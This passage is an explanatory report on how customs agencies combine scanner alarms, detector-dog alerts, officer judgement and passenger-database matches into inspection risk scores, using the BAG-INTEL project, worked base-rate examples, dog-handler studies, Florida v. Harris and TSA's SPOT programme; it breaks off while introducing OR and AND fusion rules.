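# Combining scanner alerts, officer judgement and risk data at the border: how inspection scores are built, used and audited

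## How border officers decide what to inspect

Customs and border agencies inspect people and goods entering a country, largely to find contraband. Martel Innovate, a Swiss firm that handles communication for a European research project in this field, defines contraband in airport baggage as goods that are illegal to import or that the traveller failed to declare. Its examples are drugs, tobacco, endangered species, raw food and currency. Agencies do not have the staff to open every bag or unload every truck, so officers must choose what to inspect based on incomplete evidence.

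Each piece of that evidence is a risk indicator. Examples include a scanner alarm, a detector dog's alert, an officer's sense that a traveller is behaving oddly, and a match in a police database. Some newer systems combine several risk indicators into a risk score, which is a single number or level, and recommend an inspection when the score is high enough. Engineers call the combining step fusion. An officer normally still decides whether to inspect.

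### A quick check of everything, a closer check of a few

Inspection usually has two stages. Every traveller, bag or vehicle gets a quick first check, and a small share then go to secondary inspection, where officers open the bag, question its owner or search the vehicle. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) divides its work at ports of entry this way and collects data on both stages. *Processing and Risk Assessing Incoming International Air Passengers*, a 2012 report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), described a similar arrangement in Australia. Dogs and officers assessed passengers as they arrived, and people of interest then faced questioning, a baggage examination or a personal search.

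Personal searches are the most intrusive form of inspection, and very few travellers undergo them. GAO's *Airline Passengers Selected for Personal Searches* reports that US inspectors subjected about 102,000 passengers to some form of personal search in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, out of roughly 140 million arrivals, or about one in 1,400. The count excludes passengers who had only their baggage searched. Inspectors chose whom to search based on agency policy and their own judgement and experience.

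Freight inspection is often limited by the time available to look at images. Lithuanian customs has to review around 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons on a full working day, according to the WTO's *Smarter Screening*. A train can have about 60 wagons, and analysts have up to 30 minutes to review them all, or about half a minute per wagon. In that time they must match each wagon to its customs documents and pick out the ones that need closer review or a physical inspection. The agency now uses an AI system, DIRVA, to flag possible anomalies.

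On some routes into the United States, including flights from London Heathrow and Seoul to Atlanta, the first check happens before the plane lands, when a remote screening system analyses checked bags. PNNL (2026), the US national laboratory that helped to set up the system, reports that bags for connecting flights then go straight to the next plane unless US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) refers them for further inspection.

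Customs staff in Europe often select which arriving baggage to inspect before they look at any of it. They assess the risk of the flight and may decide to run all of its baggage through an X-ray or computed tomography (CT) scanner, according to Martel Innovate. An ordinary X-ray gives a flat image, while CT combines many X-ray views into a three-dimensional one. Beyond that, officers rely mainly on experience, travellers' behaviour and the appearance of their luggage, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

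### One suitcase in the BAG-INTEL design

That progress report concerns BAG-INTEL, a research project that the European Union funded from September 2023 to August 2026. Its 24 partners in eight countries included the customs authorities of Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Italy and Spain and the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection. The project covers checked baggage on international arrivals and is designed to apply all the usual kinds of risk indicator to a single bag. Martel Innovate's *Entering the border management domain through participation in BAG-INTEL* describes the sequence.

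Baggage handlers unload the suitcase from the aircraft and put it on the conveyor belt. If the airport has a dog track, a detector dog sniffs the suitcase there and its handler enters the result. The suitcase then goes through an X-ray or CT scanner, where software measures how strongly the contents absorb the rays and tries to recognise objects. The developers planned to train this software on contraband including drugs, cigarettes and currency. The trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today reported that all bags are scanned between the aircraft and the reclaim area, so customs no longer has to decide which flights to scan.

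Other software assesses passengers using data that airlines send to the authorities. Advance Passenger Information contains identity and flight details, and Passenger Name Records contain details of the booking. Risk indicators include a route that makes no sense as a journey and a link to drug-related crime found by comparing the booking with police databases.

An officer also looks at the scan and may see something suspicious that the software did not flag. The system then combines the indicators into one overall risk assessment, under the supervision of customs officers, which is the basis for deciding whether to open the suitcase. The project's publications are not quite consistent about the officer's role in the calculation. Martel Innovate counts the officer as one of four sources, while the project's first published aggregation algorithm uses only three: outside intelligence, the dog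 and the scan.

After deciding to inspect a suitcase, customs still has to find it. By then it is on the carousel, or its owner is carrying it towards the exit. Martel Innovate calls this the main challenge of the whole operation. Customs commonly attaches a radio tag to a suspect bag right after the scan, so that an alarm goes off when the passenger carries it through a detection zone. *MVB* (2019), which introduced a large set of baggage photographs for training recognition software, points out that tags can fall off and that attaching them takes time and money. Staff must also remove the tags, which can damage the bag.

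BAG-INTEL replaces the tag with cameras that photograph the suitcase early on and recognise it again in the customs area, which is called re-identification. An officer can then stop the right passenger and inspect the suitcase by hand. Officers record what they found, and a learning system uses these records to update the knowledge used in later risk assessments.

The best recent indication of how well a camera can tell one suitcase from another comes from outside the BAG-INTEL project. *BagDINO* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general-purpose image model to the *MVB* photographs, which show 4,519 bags at two points in real airports. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers and ranks the stored bags by how closely their numbers match those of the new picture. It put the right bag first in about 87% of cases and among the first five in 96%. The failures often involved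 bags of nearly the same shape, material and colour, and the model could match the wrong one with high confidence. BAG-INTEL's progress report gives no accuracy figure for its cameras.

### What the project aimed for and what it has reported

The project described in CORDIS's *AI-based tools to streamline airport customs control* aims to detect at least 20% more contraband, improve passenger flow by at least 20%, and cut the customs staff time needed by at least 20%. The listing gives no baseline for these targets. They constrain one another, because customs could find more contraband by opening more bags, but that would take more staff time.

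The Bag-Intel project chose three airports for trials with different set-ups. Bielby (2024) reported in *Bag-Intel prepares for third project at Madrid-Barajas Airport* that Billund in Denmark was to have the full system with a dog track. Thessaloniki in Greece was to have it without dogs, but with a handheld reader that takes the departure airport and other details from the bag tag before the scan. At Madrid-Barajas, the team was still discussing whether to use actors or real passengers. With actors, the team would know which bags contained the target items and could measure how many the system found. A trial with real passengers would show how the system copes with ordinary luggage, but nobody would know for certain what was in the bags that officers let through.

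The published progress report covers the project up to February 2025. By then, the project had built parts of the system but had tested few of them together. It had collected scans of drugs that a customs partner provided and was using them to train the recognition software. Cameras in Billund were taking pictures, but those for the other two airports had not yet been installed. The team had a first version of the algorithms that combine the risk indicators, and a computer simulation (a "digital twin") of part of Thessaloniki airport. It had not yet tested the integrated system with realistic data. The report contains no detection rates.

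The project has published little since. In May 2026 its publication list, CORDIS's *Intelligent system for improved efficiency and effectiveness*, held four early or mid-term reports and three conference papers. In mid-2026 Martel Innovate announced a final evaluation phase for August and wrote of "breakthrough results", but gave no figure (*Martel Solidifies its Footprint in the Border Management Domain*, 2026). No final results appear to be public as of early December 2026, so it is not known whether the system met any of its 20% targets. The partners have moved on to related work. A successor called CustomAI, which covers sea containers, parcels and cultural goods, began in November 2025, and Martel Innovate expected a further project, BorderAI, to start in autumn 2026.

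### What an alarm is worth: 100,000 bags

Without trial results, a worked example is the clearest way to show the problems such a system faces. **Its figures are invented** and do not describe any real airport or machine.

Suppose 100,000 bags arrive and 100 of them contain contraband. The prevalence, or share of bags with contraband, is 0.1%. Every bag goes through a scanner. Its hit rate is 80%, meaning it raises an alarm for 80 of every 100 bags with contraband. Its false alarm rate is 10%, meaning it also raises an alarm for 10 of every 100 bags without contraband.

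| | Contraband | No contraband | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 80 | 9,990 | 10,070 |
| Scanner raises no alarm | 20 | 89,910 | 89,930 |
| All bags | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The scanner flags 10,070 bags, and 80 of them contain contraband. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 0.8%. An officer who opens every flagged bag will find contraband in about one of every 126.

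People easily confuse the share of flagged bags that contain contraband with the hit rate, which is the share of contraband bags that the scanner flags. An officer responding to an alarm needs the first figure, because the bag is already flagged and its contents are unknown. The two figures differ by a factor of a hundred in this example because clean bags outnumber bags with contraband by 999 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more alarms than the contraband does.

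The scanner is still useful. Officers would find contraband in 80 of the 10,070 bags it flags, compared with an expected 10 or so if they opened the same number at random.

A scanner's positive predictive value changes with prevalence, even when the scanner stays the same. Suppose customs scans only flights it considers risky, and 1,000 of the 100,000 bags on those flights contain contraband. The same scanner now raises 800 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, and its positive predictive value rises to 7.5%. A positive predictive value from one airport or one set of flights therefore does not carry over to another. For the same reason, a trial with actors, in which a large share of the bags may contain a target item, can make alarms look much more trustworthy than they would be in daily use.

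Most detectors produce a graded score, and someone sets a threshold above which the system recommends an inspection. Suppose customs raises the threshold, lowering the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% and the hit rate from 80% to 60%. The system now flags 2,058 bags, of which 60 contain contraband, so the positive predictive value is 2.9%. Officers open about 8,000 fewer bags, but 20 more bags with contraband get through. Catching those 20 would have required about 400 needless searches each. Martel Innovate describes BAG-INTEL's objective as inspecting only the bags that contain contraband. Moving the threshold of an imperfect detector cannot achieve that without missing some contraband. It would take a better detector or additional evidence from other sources.

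### Two errors and who bears them

*Risk-based Customs' Intrusive Inspection Decision Making* (2025), a conference paper that Mohamed Eid wrote for BAG-INTEL, describes two errors customs can make, missing a bag with illegal goods in it and opening a clean one. In the example, the original threshold results in 20 missed bags and 9,990 clean bags opened.

When officers miss a bag, the harm falls mostly on people outside the airport and depends on the contents. Undeclared tobacco costs the treasury some duty. Raw food can bring in animal disease, and drugs harm the people who use them and those around them. Hardly anyone notices the error at the time, because the passenger walks out like everyone else.

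A needless search delays the traveller, who has to watch a stranger go through their belongings and may miss a connection. It also takes up customs staff time, and officers who open bag after bag and find nothing may start to discount the alarms. Some travellers may be affected more than others, since someone whose regular journey happens to look illogical in the booking data could attract attention on every trip. Partly for this reason, CBP reviews the rules it uses to target travellers. According to GAO, the reviews check that a rule does not have an unjustifiable impact on legitimate travellers.

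A mistake in re-identification causes both errors at once. Suppose the cameras in the example performed as well as the model that Barletta and colleagues tested, and officers stopped only the owner of the best match. Of the 80 bags that the scanner rightly flagged, they would open about 70. The other 10 or so would leave the airport unopened, and officers would instead search the luggage of people with very similar suitcases. Checking the five best matches would recover about 7 of those 10, but officers would also have to check more bags unrelated to the alarm.

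## What scanners, dogs, officers and databases can each detect

In the worked example, the scanner had the same hit rate and false alarm rate for every bag. Real risk indicators rarely have such simple rates. An X-ray machine responds to materials and shapes, a dog to odours, an officer to what a traveller does or carries, and a database search to existing records. These are all indirect signs of contraband, so each source makes its own kind of mistake. Researchers have measured some of these mistakes fairly well but have hardly measured others.

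### Scanners

Scanner software can identify items by material, shape, or both. To detect a material such as an explosive or a drug, it flags anything that absorbs X-rays in a similar way, which includes some harmless goods. It can recognise a shape, such as a pistol, only after training on many labelled images.

Researchers have published error rates for scanners that look for explosives in cabin baggage before departure. These scanners draw a red frame on the X-ray image around the part that might contain explosive material. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for advanced machines that X-ray a bag from several angles, based on a 2018 study by Hättenschwiler and colleagues.

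The scanner in the worked example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, falls inside both ranges. Across the 100,000 bags, scanners within these ranges would find 75 to 90 of the 100 bags with contraband and flag between about 6,000 and 20,000 clean ones. Customs staff would notice the difference in false alarms much more than the difference in contraband found. Designers partly determine where a machine falls by setting its threshold, and according to Huegli and colleagues they usually accept more false alarms to catch more targets.

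Figures for detecting explosives in cabin bags do not apply to contraband in suitcases, because customs looks for a much wider range of goods, including ordinary items in quantities over the limit. A scanner may show a traveller's cigarettes clearly, but the image cannot show whether they are contraband, which depends on the traveller's allowance and whether the traveller declared them.

A single accuracy percentage is also a poor guide to a scanner, so buyers need the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately. For their experiment, Huegli and colleagues simulated a detector on 534 images, 64 of which contained a bomb. The detector flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms. It classified about 91% of the images correctly, although it missed a quarter of the bombs. A detector that never raised an alarm would have classified about 88% correctly. With contraband in only one bag in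 a thousand, as in the worked example, that same detector would be 99.9% accurate.

The detector can also miscue, putting the red frame around something harmless while the bag contains a gun or a knife elsewhere. Someone who opened the whole bag would find the weapon and might count the alarm as a success, but someone who checked only the framed area would find nothing and might let the bag go. The screeners in this experiment missed more knives when the frame was in the wrong place.

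Software that recognises weapons by shape is newer, and outsiders know less about how well it works. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarises a study of these systems that the programme released in February 2026. Many suppliers make strong claims, but these have been difficult to check independently. The study found that a shortage of training images holds the technology back. Complete guns are rare in baggage and gun parts are rarer still, so developers struggle to collect enough good images. Meanwhile, customs and police in Europe and elsewhere report that parts make up a growing share of their firearms seizures.

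A system can pass a test made up of familiar weapons and still do badly on those smugglers now send, so the study recommends that certifiers keep revising their tests with help from people who investigate firearms trafficking. It also proposes a shared European library of scans for training and testing, which would let a customs agency compare two suppliers on the same images. At present, an agency may have little besides each supplier's own results.

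Customs agencies have begun to build their own software for cargo. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), who all work for Indian customs, describe a system the agency has been developing since 2022 in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*. It uses four kinds of model. The first proposes how to classify the goods under India's tariff, the second marks where an object lies in the container, the third checks whether the image looks as uniform as the declared goods should, and the fourth estimates whether the weight fits the declaration. An officer examines the image alongside the models' results and marks the image "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

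Two of these models detect mismatches between the scan and the paperwork. They can be trained without images of contraband, which partly avoids the shortage of training images. The approach suits freight, where the importer has declared the container's contents, but would be of little use for suitcases, because passengers do not itemise what they pack.

The marking model outputs a position, a label and normally a confidence score. When the score is 0.9, the probability that the container holds contraband can be much lower than 90%, because developers train such models on collections in which the target is far more common than in real traffic.

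Utpat and colleagues write that the system has raised the "hit rate", which they define as the proportion of the models' predictions that led officers to an irregularity (the positive predictive value, in this report's terms), but they give no figure. Any figure would partly reflect India's practice of scanning only consignments that its risk rules have already selected, among which irregularities are probably more common than in trade as a whole. Officers found contraband with the system, including firecrackers in a consignment declared as miscellaneous items, but the article does not estimate how much they missed.

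### Detector dogs

A dog detects odour and signals it by sitting, lying down or barking, depending on its training. The handler then reports an alert. A system like BAG-INTEL receives the handler's report, so the error rate is for the dog and handler combined.

Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field*, a study of how they train and test their dogs, said that a dog's responses can be subtle or ambiguous and that they must interpret them from experience with that particular dog. One remarked that a dog, unlike a firearm, does not work the same way for everyone who handles it. *You Are Not My Handler!* tested this with nine dogs, each working with two handlers. The dogs' hit rate was significantly lower with the second handler, and three of the nine did not work for that person at all. An agency should therefore retest a certified dog when it gives the dog to a new handler.

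Controlled tests are the usual way to measure hit rates and false alarm rates, because the organisers know where the targets are. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) asked 20 professional canine teams to search three rooms. The targets were drugs, explosives or other substances, depending on what each dog had learned to find. The first two rooms each contained one hidden target, and the third contained none. Half the teams found the target in the first room, and 65% found it in the second. Eight of the 20 teams (40%) reported an alert in the empty room.

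These are poor results for professionals, and police dogs have done considerably better in larger tests at their own training grounds. The results also come from only 20 teams, so the actual false alarm rate for an empty room could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The 40% figure is for a whole room, where a dog has many places to go wrong. It is not a suitable estimate for baggage, because the false alarm rate for a single suitcase on a conveyor belt could be far lower.

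In the same experiment, dogs seem to have noticed something at the targets their teams missed, but did not show it clearly enough for the handler to call an alert. When professional teams missed a target, the dog had still sniffed at it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. Letting handlers enter "interested" as well as "alert" or "no alert" might preserve some of this information, although long sniffing would produce false alarms too.

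### What the handler believes

If a dog watches its handler for hints, its alert may reflect the handler's suspicion. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested this with 18 agency-certified teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, they ran the test in a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives, and neither the dogs nor the handlers had been there before.

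The researchers told handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained a target scent, so every alert was wrong. One room had only the red paper. Another had only decoys, sausage and tennis balls, to draw the dogs' interest to a false location. A third had both, with the paper placed at the decoy, and the fourth had neither.

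Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, or about 1.6 per search. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the marked spot than anywhere else. The paper, a hint to the handlers, influenced the location of alerts more than the sausage and toys, which a dog would want.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from it, that dogs simply follow their handlers. The paper clearly changed where the alerts happened, but its effect on how many there were is less certain. The average number of alerts did not differ between the four kinds of room, although more searches ended without an alert in rooms that had no paper. The researchers had also led handlers to expect scents in every room, and no comparison group expected to find nothing, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 225 false alerts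 would have happened anyway.

The experiment also cannot show whether the dogs responded to unintended signals, such as a glance or a pause, or did nothing special while the handlers saw alerts because they expected them. This is because observers recorded only what the handlers reported. Lisa Lit, a former dog handler, told UC Davis that someone should repeat the experiment with video. The team added that the results do not mean that dogs and handlers cannot perform well.

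DeChant and colleagues did film their searches. They told half the handlers that the three rooms held exactly two targets and told the others nothing about the number. The two groups gave false alerts in the empty room about equally often. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because the information was true and fairly vague, each group had only ten professional teams, and in a survey afterwards both groups reported similar expectations of finding something in the last room. The researchers also noted that, unlike Lit and colleagues, they had not given handlers a strong belief that a scent was present.

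Customs work could resemble either experiment. A handler who meets an ordinary flight has no particular reason to suspect one suitcase, but a handler called over to check a bag that a scanner has just flagged has, in effect, been told where the red paper is. BAG-INTEL's design puts the dog before the scanner, so the scan result can't influence the handler, though the handler may still know that customs considers the flight risky.

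The order affects the alert's value as evidence. In *Cueing and Probable Cause*, Ensminger and Papet (2011) defended detection dogs against sweeping criticism based on the church experiment, but accepted that if a handler passes a hunch to the dog, the dog's alert does not independently support the hunch. They recommended that trainers always include searches with nothing to find, since handlers will often face this at work.

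### What records from daily work show

Records of real searches avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they usually measure something different. Police in New South Wales, Australia, use dogs to detect drugs on people in public places, including music festivals. According to InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023), between 2013 and June 2023 officers carried out more than 94,000 searches after a dog's indication, and nearly 71,000 of them found no illicit drugs. The newspaper concluded that the dogs are wrong in 75% of cases.

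That figure is the share of alerts that led to nothing, and the dogs' false alarm rate could be much lower. Suppose a dog has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 2% of the people it sniffs are carrying drugs. About a quarter of its alerts would be correct, which matches the Australian record. A dog with a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2.5% would have the same share of correct alerts. To tell the two dogs apart, the police would need to know how many people each dog sniffed and how many of the people it ignored were carrying drugs.

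The police also dispute what counts as an error. In AAP's *False drug dog signs driving obscenely high searches*, a police spokeswoman said that most searches led either to drugs or to the person admitting recent contact with them. A trainer would say a dog that smells cannabis smoke on a jacket is correct, even though the wearer is then searched and nothing is found. Cate Faehrmann, the member of parliament who obtained the search figures, objected to counting admissions made under pressure as successes.

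The dogs look somewhat better in data on strip searches. Redfern Legal Centre (2025), a community legal centre in Sydney, analysed police data for 2014 to 2023. Officers found an illicit substance in 40.4% of the 6,716 strip searches that followed a dog's indication, and in about 11% of the more than 75,000 other strip searches. The comparison is rough, because officers strip-search people for many reasons and presumably chose only some of those whom a dog had indicated. Even so, it suggests that a dog's indication is some evidence that a person is carrying an illicit substance.

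Officers found something more often in later years. NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, shows that they did so in 217 of 355 strip searches after a dog's indication in 2024 (61%), and in 132 of 213 in 2025 (62%). A change in whom police strip-searched, or in how they recorded the results, is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the dogs. Officers were carrying out far fewer of these searches than before, and the success rate of strip searches of all kinds had also risen, from 13.5% over the earlier decade to 41% in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

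The UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI, 2016) examined the dog unit at Manchester Airport. Between November 2014 and June 2015, its dogs led to 56 seizures of meat, dairy and other animal products, 23 of cigarettes and six of other tobacco. They detected no Class A drugs, the UK's most serious category, although Border Force ranked heroin and cocaine as a very high priority. Many of the food seizures were small amounts of cheese or sausage that British holidaymakers had brought home. The inspectors accepted that these alerts were accurate but thought they did little to protect public health.

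The record does not establish whether the dogs could detect cocaine, because it does not show how many bags with cocaine passed in front of them, and there may have been none. A field record like this depends on where an agency sends its dogs as well as on how well they detect drugs. Staff said that managers routinely sent dogs to flights they considered high-risk and left out some others, and the inspectors recommended directing the dogs at the highest-priority goods.

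### Florida v. Harris

The US Supreme Court decided how much such records should count in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a unanimous ruling written by Justice Elena Kagan (full text on FindLaw). A Florida officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. The officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. The officer searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again, and Aldo alerted again, but that search found nothing of interest.

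Police need "probable cause" for such a search, meaning a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Florida's highest court had ruled that training and a certificate were not enough to show that a dog was reliable. The state also had to produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including alerts after which officers found nothing. Aldo's handler had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so the state could never have met this requirement.

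The Supreme Court overturned that decision. Kagan reasoned that field records omit some of a dog's mistakes and count some correct alerts as mistakes. If a dog fails to alert to a car with drugs, officers do not search it and nobody discovers the mistake. If a dog alerts and officers find nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs were well hidden or had left an odour. Harris used methamphetamine regularly and could have left its smell on the door handle. In a controlled test, by contrast, the organisers know where the drugs are. The Court therefore held that a certificate, or recent success in a proper training programme, can be enough to trust a dog's alert unless the defendant successfully challenges that evidence.

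The objection to field records is sound for hit rates but less convincing for false alarms. Leftover odour may explain why a dog alerted, and that is what counts when judging its sense of smell. But an officer deciding whether to open a vehicle also needs to know how often such alerts lead to a find. A dog that reliably detects the odour of drugs that have already been removed will cause many fruitless searches, however well it does in tests. Kagan answered that the law requires only a fair probability, judged before the search, and that an alert normally provides one, though the opinion doesn't say how high a fair probability must be.

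If the handler knows where the drugs are, a controlled test may measure how well the dog reads the handler's cues. Harris's lawyers made this point in the Supreme Court, but the justices declined to consider it because the lawyers had not raised it at trial. The ruling still allows defendants to argue that certification standards were too lax, to ask about the dog's performance in the field, and to argue that an officer cued the dog in a particular case. The church experiment could be relevant to any of these challenges.

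The people who run a test also choose what share of the items contain the target substance. Like a trial with actors, the test therefore cannot show what share of a dog's alerts would be correct in daily use. An agency needs test results to measure how well the dog detects, along with field records to measure the results of using it. The Court ruled on a traffic stop and did not consider how customs should weigh an alert against other evidence about a suitcase.

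### Officers' impressions

Officers notice things that the machines in the baggage hall don't measure, such as an odd answer to a question or clothes that do not fit the stated purpose of a trip. These impressions become usable evidence only when the officer refers the traveller for secondary inspection or writes down the reason.

Most of the evidence on judging travellers by their behaviour comes from airport security. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced a programme called SPOT in fiscal year 2007. Its behaviour detection officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. They referred those who met certain criteria for a pat-down and a bag search, and sometimes to the police. By 2012 about 3,000 of these officers were working at 176 airports, and the programme had cost around $900 million.

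*Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no adequate evidence that spotting deception from behaviour works. The auditors examined four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies and together covered more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who tried to spot deception from behaviour did as well as chance or slightly better, and GAO put their accuracy at 54%.

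Officers who are right 54% of the time do only slightly better than if they chose people at random. Suppose they judged the owners of the 100,000 bags in the worked example and were equally accurate about guilty and innocent people. They would pick out 54 of the 100 travellers with contraband, along with 45,954 of the others. About one in 850 of those they picked would be carrying contraband, compared with one in 1,000 of all travellers.

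The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, disagreed with the auditors. Its 2011 study had found that SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, such as one with a fraudulent document. But the officers knew which passengers SPOT had selected and which had been chosen at random, so they may have treated the two groups differently. The airports also joined the study at different times of year, when different kinds of passengers were travelling. GAO concluded that the study could not show that SPOT was effective.

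Officers also seem to have applied the criteria differently. Referral rates varied significantly between airports, although some variation is expected because airports have different passengers. Of the 25 behaviour detection officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective. Two officers may disagree about whether they have seen the same sign, which would make it difficult to assign the method a single error rate.

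TSA later cut its list of behavioural signs from 94 to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources provided valid evidence, for eight of the 36 signs. Another 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations by police or industry groups. In the same year TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme and began moving about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening. GAO also noted in 2017 that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its baggage screening and explosives dogs but none for behaviour detection.

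TSA still lacked valid evidence showing which of the other 28 signs worked after ten years of using them, though some of them may work. The research on lying covers only part of what customs officers do, since they can also look at documents and luggage, ask questions and check the answers. At Manchester, ICIBI found that seizures of counterfeit goods usually resulted from an officer's knowledge of the products and experience with earlier cases. In another case, an officer thought a passenger in the customs channel was acting suspiciously and found two stun guns in his luggage.

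Such cases show that officers' judgement can succeed, but not how often it does. The inspectors drew all 100 of their sample cases from seizures. The agency's guidance at the time did not require officers to record a stop if a standard examination found nothing of interest. An officer might stop three people or 300 for each find, and the records would look the same. Nobody could therefore have worked out the false alarm rate of officers' impressions at that airport afterwards.

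### Watchlists and passenger-data rules

Databases provide two kinds of evidence. A watchlist match means that a traveller appears to be a particular person the authorities are already interested in. A passenger-data rule flags people whose journey or booking fits a pattern, even if they were previously unknown to the authorities.

A watchlist match can be wrong because the traveller is someone else, or because the record is mistaken or out of date. Lai, Yanushkevich and Shmerko (2020), in *Risk Assessment in the Face-based Watchlist Screening in e-Borders*, concentrate on mistaken identity. They describe watchlist checks that use only text, such as a name, date of birth and place of birth. These details are unreliable, partly because people can give false ones and because two people can share a name and birthday. Even if only one innocent traveller in a thousand triggered a false match,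 checking 100,000 people would stop about 100 innocent travellers, which might be more than the number of passengers who were really on the list.

Adding photographs can help, but it also introduces new errors. Face recognition software scores how similar two pictures are and counts a score above a set threshold as a match. Watchlist photographs are often poor because many come from surveillance cameras and show people who were not posing. This makes it harder to find a threshold that avoids both false matches and missed ones.

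These errors affect some people more than others. Lai and colleagues use a classification from speaker and face recognition research that names types of people after animals. "Sheep" are easy to recognise correctly. "Goats" match poorly even with other pictures of themselves, so a system tends to miss them. "Lambs" are easy to mistake for someone else, and "wolves" are good at passing for others. In experiments on two large photograph collections, the researchers treated the 2.5% of people with the weakest matches to their own pictures as goats and another 2.5% as wolves or lambs. Those shares are a convention, so they do not measure how common such people are at a border.

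The classification explains why an average error rate can be misleading. A system might wrongly match only one traveller in a thousand overall, yet stop the same person on nearly every trip because they resemble someone on the list. Correcting that person's case would help them more than slightly lowering the average error rate. Lai and colleagues recommend reassessing the list whenever someone adds, replaces or deletes an image, since each change can alter who gets confused with whom.

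Passenger-data rules can flag an illogical route or a traveller's link to drug-related crime, the two examples BAG-INTEL gives. They can also mark for extra attention flights or countries from which customs has made seizures before.

A rule can flag an innocent person even when the data are correct and the rule works as designed. For example, a traveller may have taken a strange route because it was cheaper or because they were visiting a relative on the way. An officer can often resolve a watchlist match by checking the passport more carefully, but checking a pattern match usually means questioning the traveller or opening their bag. Patterns that involve nationality or travel history can also affect some groups more than others, an issue that a Canadian review of passenger targeting has examined.

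Rules based on past seizures can go out of date without anyone noticing. At Manchester Airport, earlier finds, including several on flights from Pakistan, helped to determine which flights customs targeted. Customs finds contraband where it searches, so each find seems to confirm that it was searching in the right place. Smuggling on other routes would not appear in the data. Officers there disagreed about whether the traditional targets were still the right ones. ICIBI advised the Home Office, the responsible ministry, to consider whether the deployment of staff and dogs had become predictable.

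The quality of the records also limits such rules. Of the 50 passenger seizures that the inspectors examined at Manchester, 15 had no nationality on record, so anyone using these cases to build a rule about nationality would lack that information for nearly a third of them. Electronic and paper records agreed exactly in only 59 of 100 passenger and freight cases, but most of the differences were of minutes in the time of an event and are probably harmless.

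If officers record the outcome of every follow-up check, an agency can work out how many of its database matches were wrong, but it cannot use those checks to count the smugglers its lists and rules missed.

### The four sources compared

In this table, "in the field" means in daily work, where nobody knows in advance which bags contain contraband.

| Source | Output | Main error | Is the error rate known in the field? |
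|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | An alarm, often with a frame on the image; sometimes a label and a confidence score | Flags harmless goods that resemble the target; misses things it has few training images of | Partly. Published ranges exist for explosives in cabin baggage (75–90% hits, 6–20% false alarms), but BAG-INTEL has published none for contraband in suitcases |
| Dog and handler | An alert that the handler reports | Alerts with nothing to find, because of leftover odour or the handler's expectations | Partly. Police in New South Wales know what share of searches find drugs, but not how many people with drugs the dogs miss |
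| Officer | An impression, which may lead to a referral | Mistakes nervous or unusual behaviour for a sign of guilt | No. TSA had no effectiveness data for behaviour detection in 2017, and officers at Manchester did not have to record every stop that found nothing |
| Database | A match with a listed person, or a fit with a risk pattern | Wrong person, outdated record, or an innocent journey that fits the pattern | Partly at best. Agencies can count wrong matches if officers record every outcome, but not the people whom the lists and rules overlook |

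## How several signals are combined into one score

Fusion has to turn the different outputs of these four sources into one score or recommendation for each bag. If the outputs are only shown together on one screen, staff still have to combine them in their heads. This was the case at Phoenix airport, which by 2007 had linked the metal detectors, CT scanners, explosives detectors and cameras at one set of checkpoints to a central station that only displayed the results, according to the US National Research Council's *Fusion of Security System Data to Improve Airport Security* (2007), which advised TSA.

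The National Research Council divides fusion into three steps. Engineers first clean the data, put them on common scales and measure how uncertain each source is. They then link the data that belong together, such as a dog's alert and the suitcase that triggered it on a baggage belt, because later calculations can't correct a wrong match. Finally, they estimate how likely the bag is to contain what they are looking for. The methods below differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

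A system can combine the detectors' decisions (alarm or no alarm) or their measurements. If it uses only decisions, a scanner reading just below the alarm threshold counts the same as a reading of zero. Combining the measurements preserves that difference, but it takes more preparation and costs more to maintain. Most of TSA's fusion projects in 2007 combined decisions.

### OR and AND rules

Under an OR rule, the system recommends an inspection if any detector raises an alarm. Under an AND rule, it does so only if all of them do. Suppose a detector dog joins the scanner in the worked example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These figures are invented too. If h₁ and h₂ are the two hit rates, the combined hit rates are:

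OR: 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂)

AND: h₁ × h₂

The same formulas give the combined false alarm rates.

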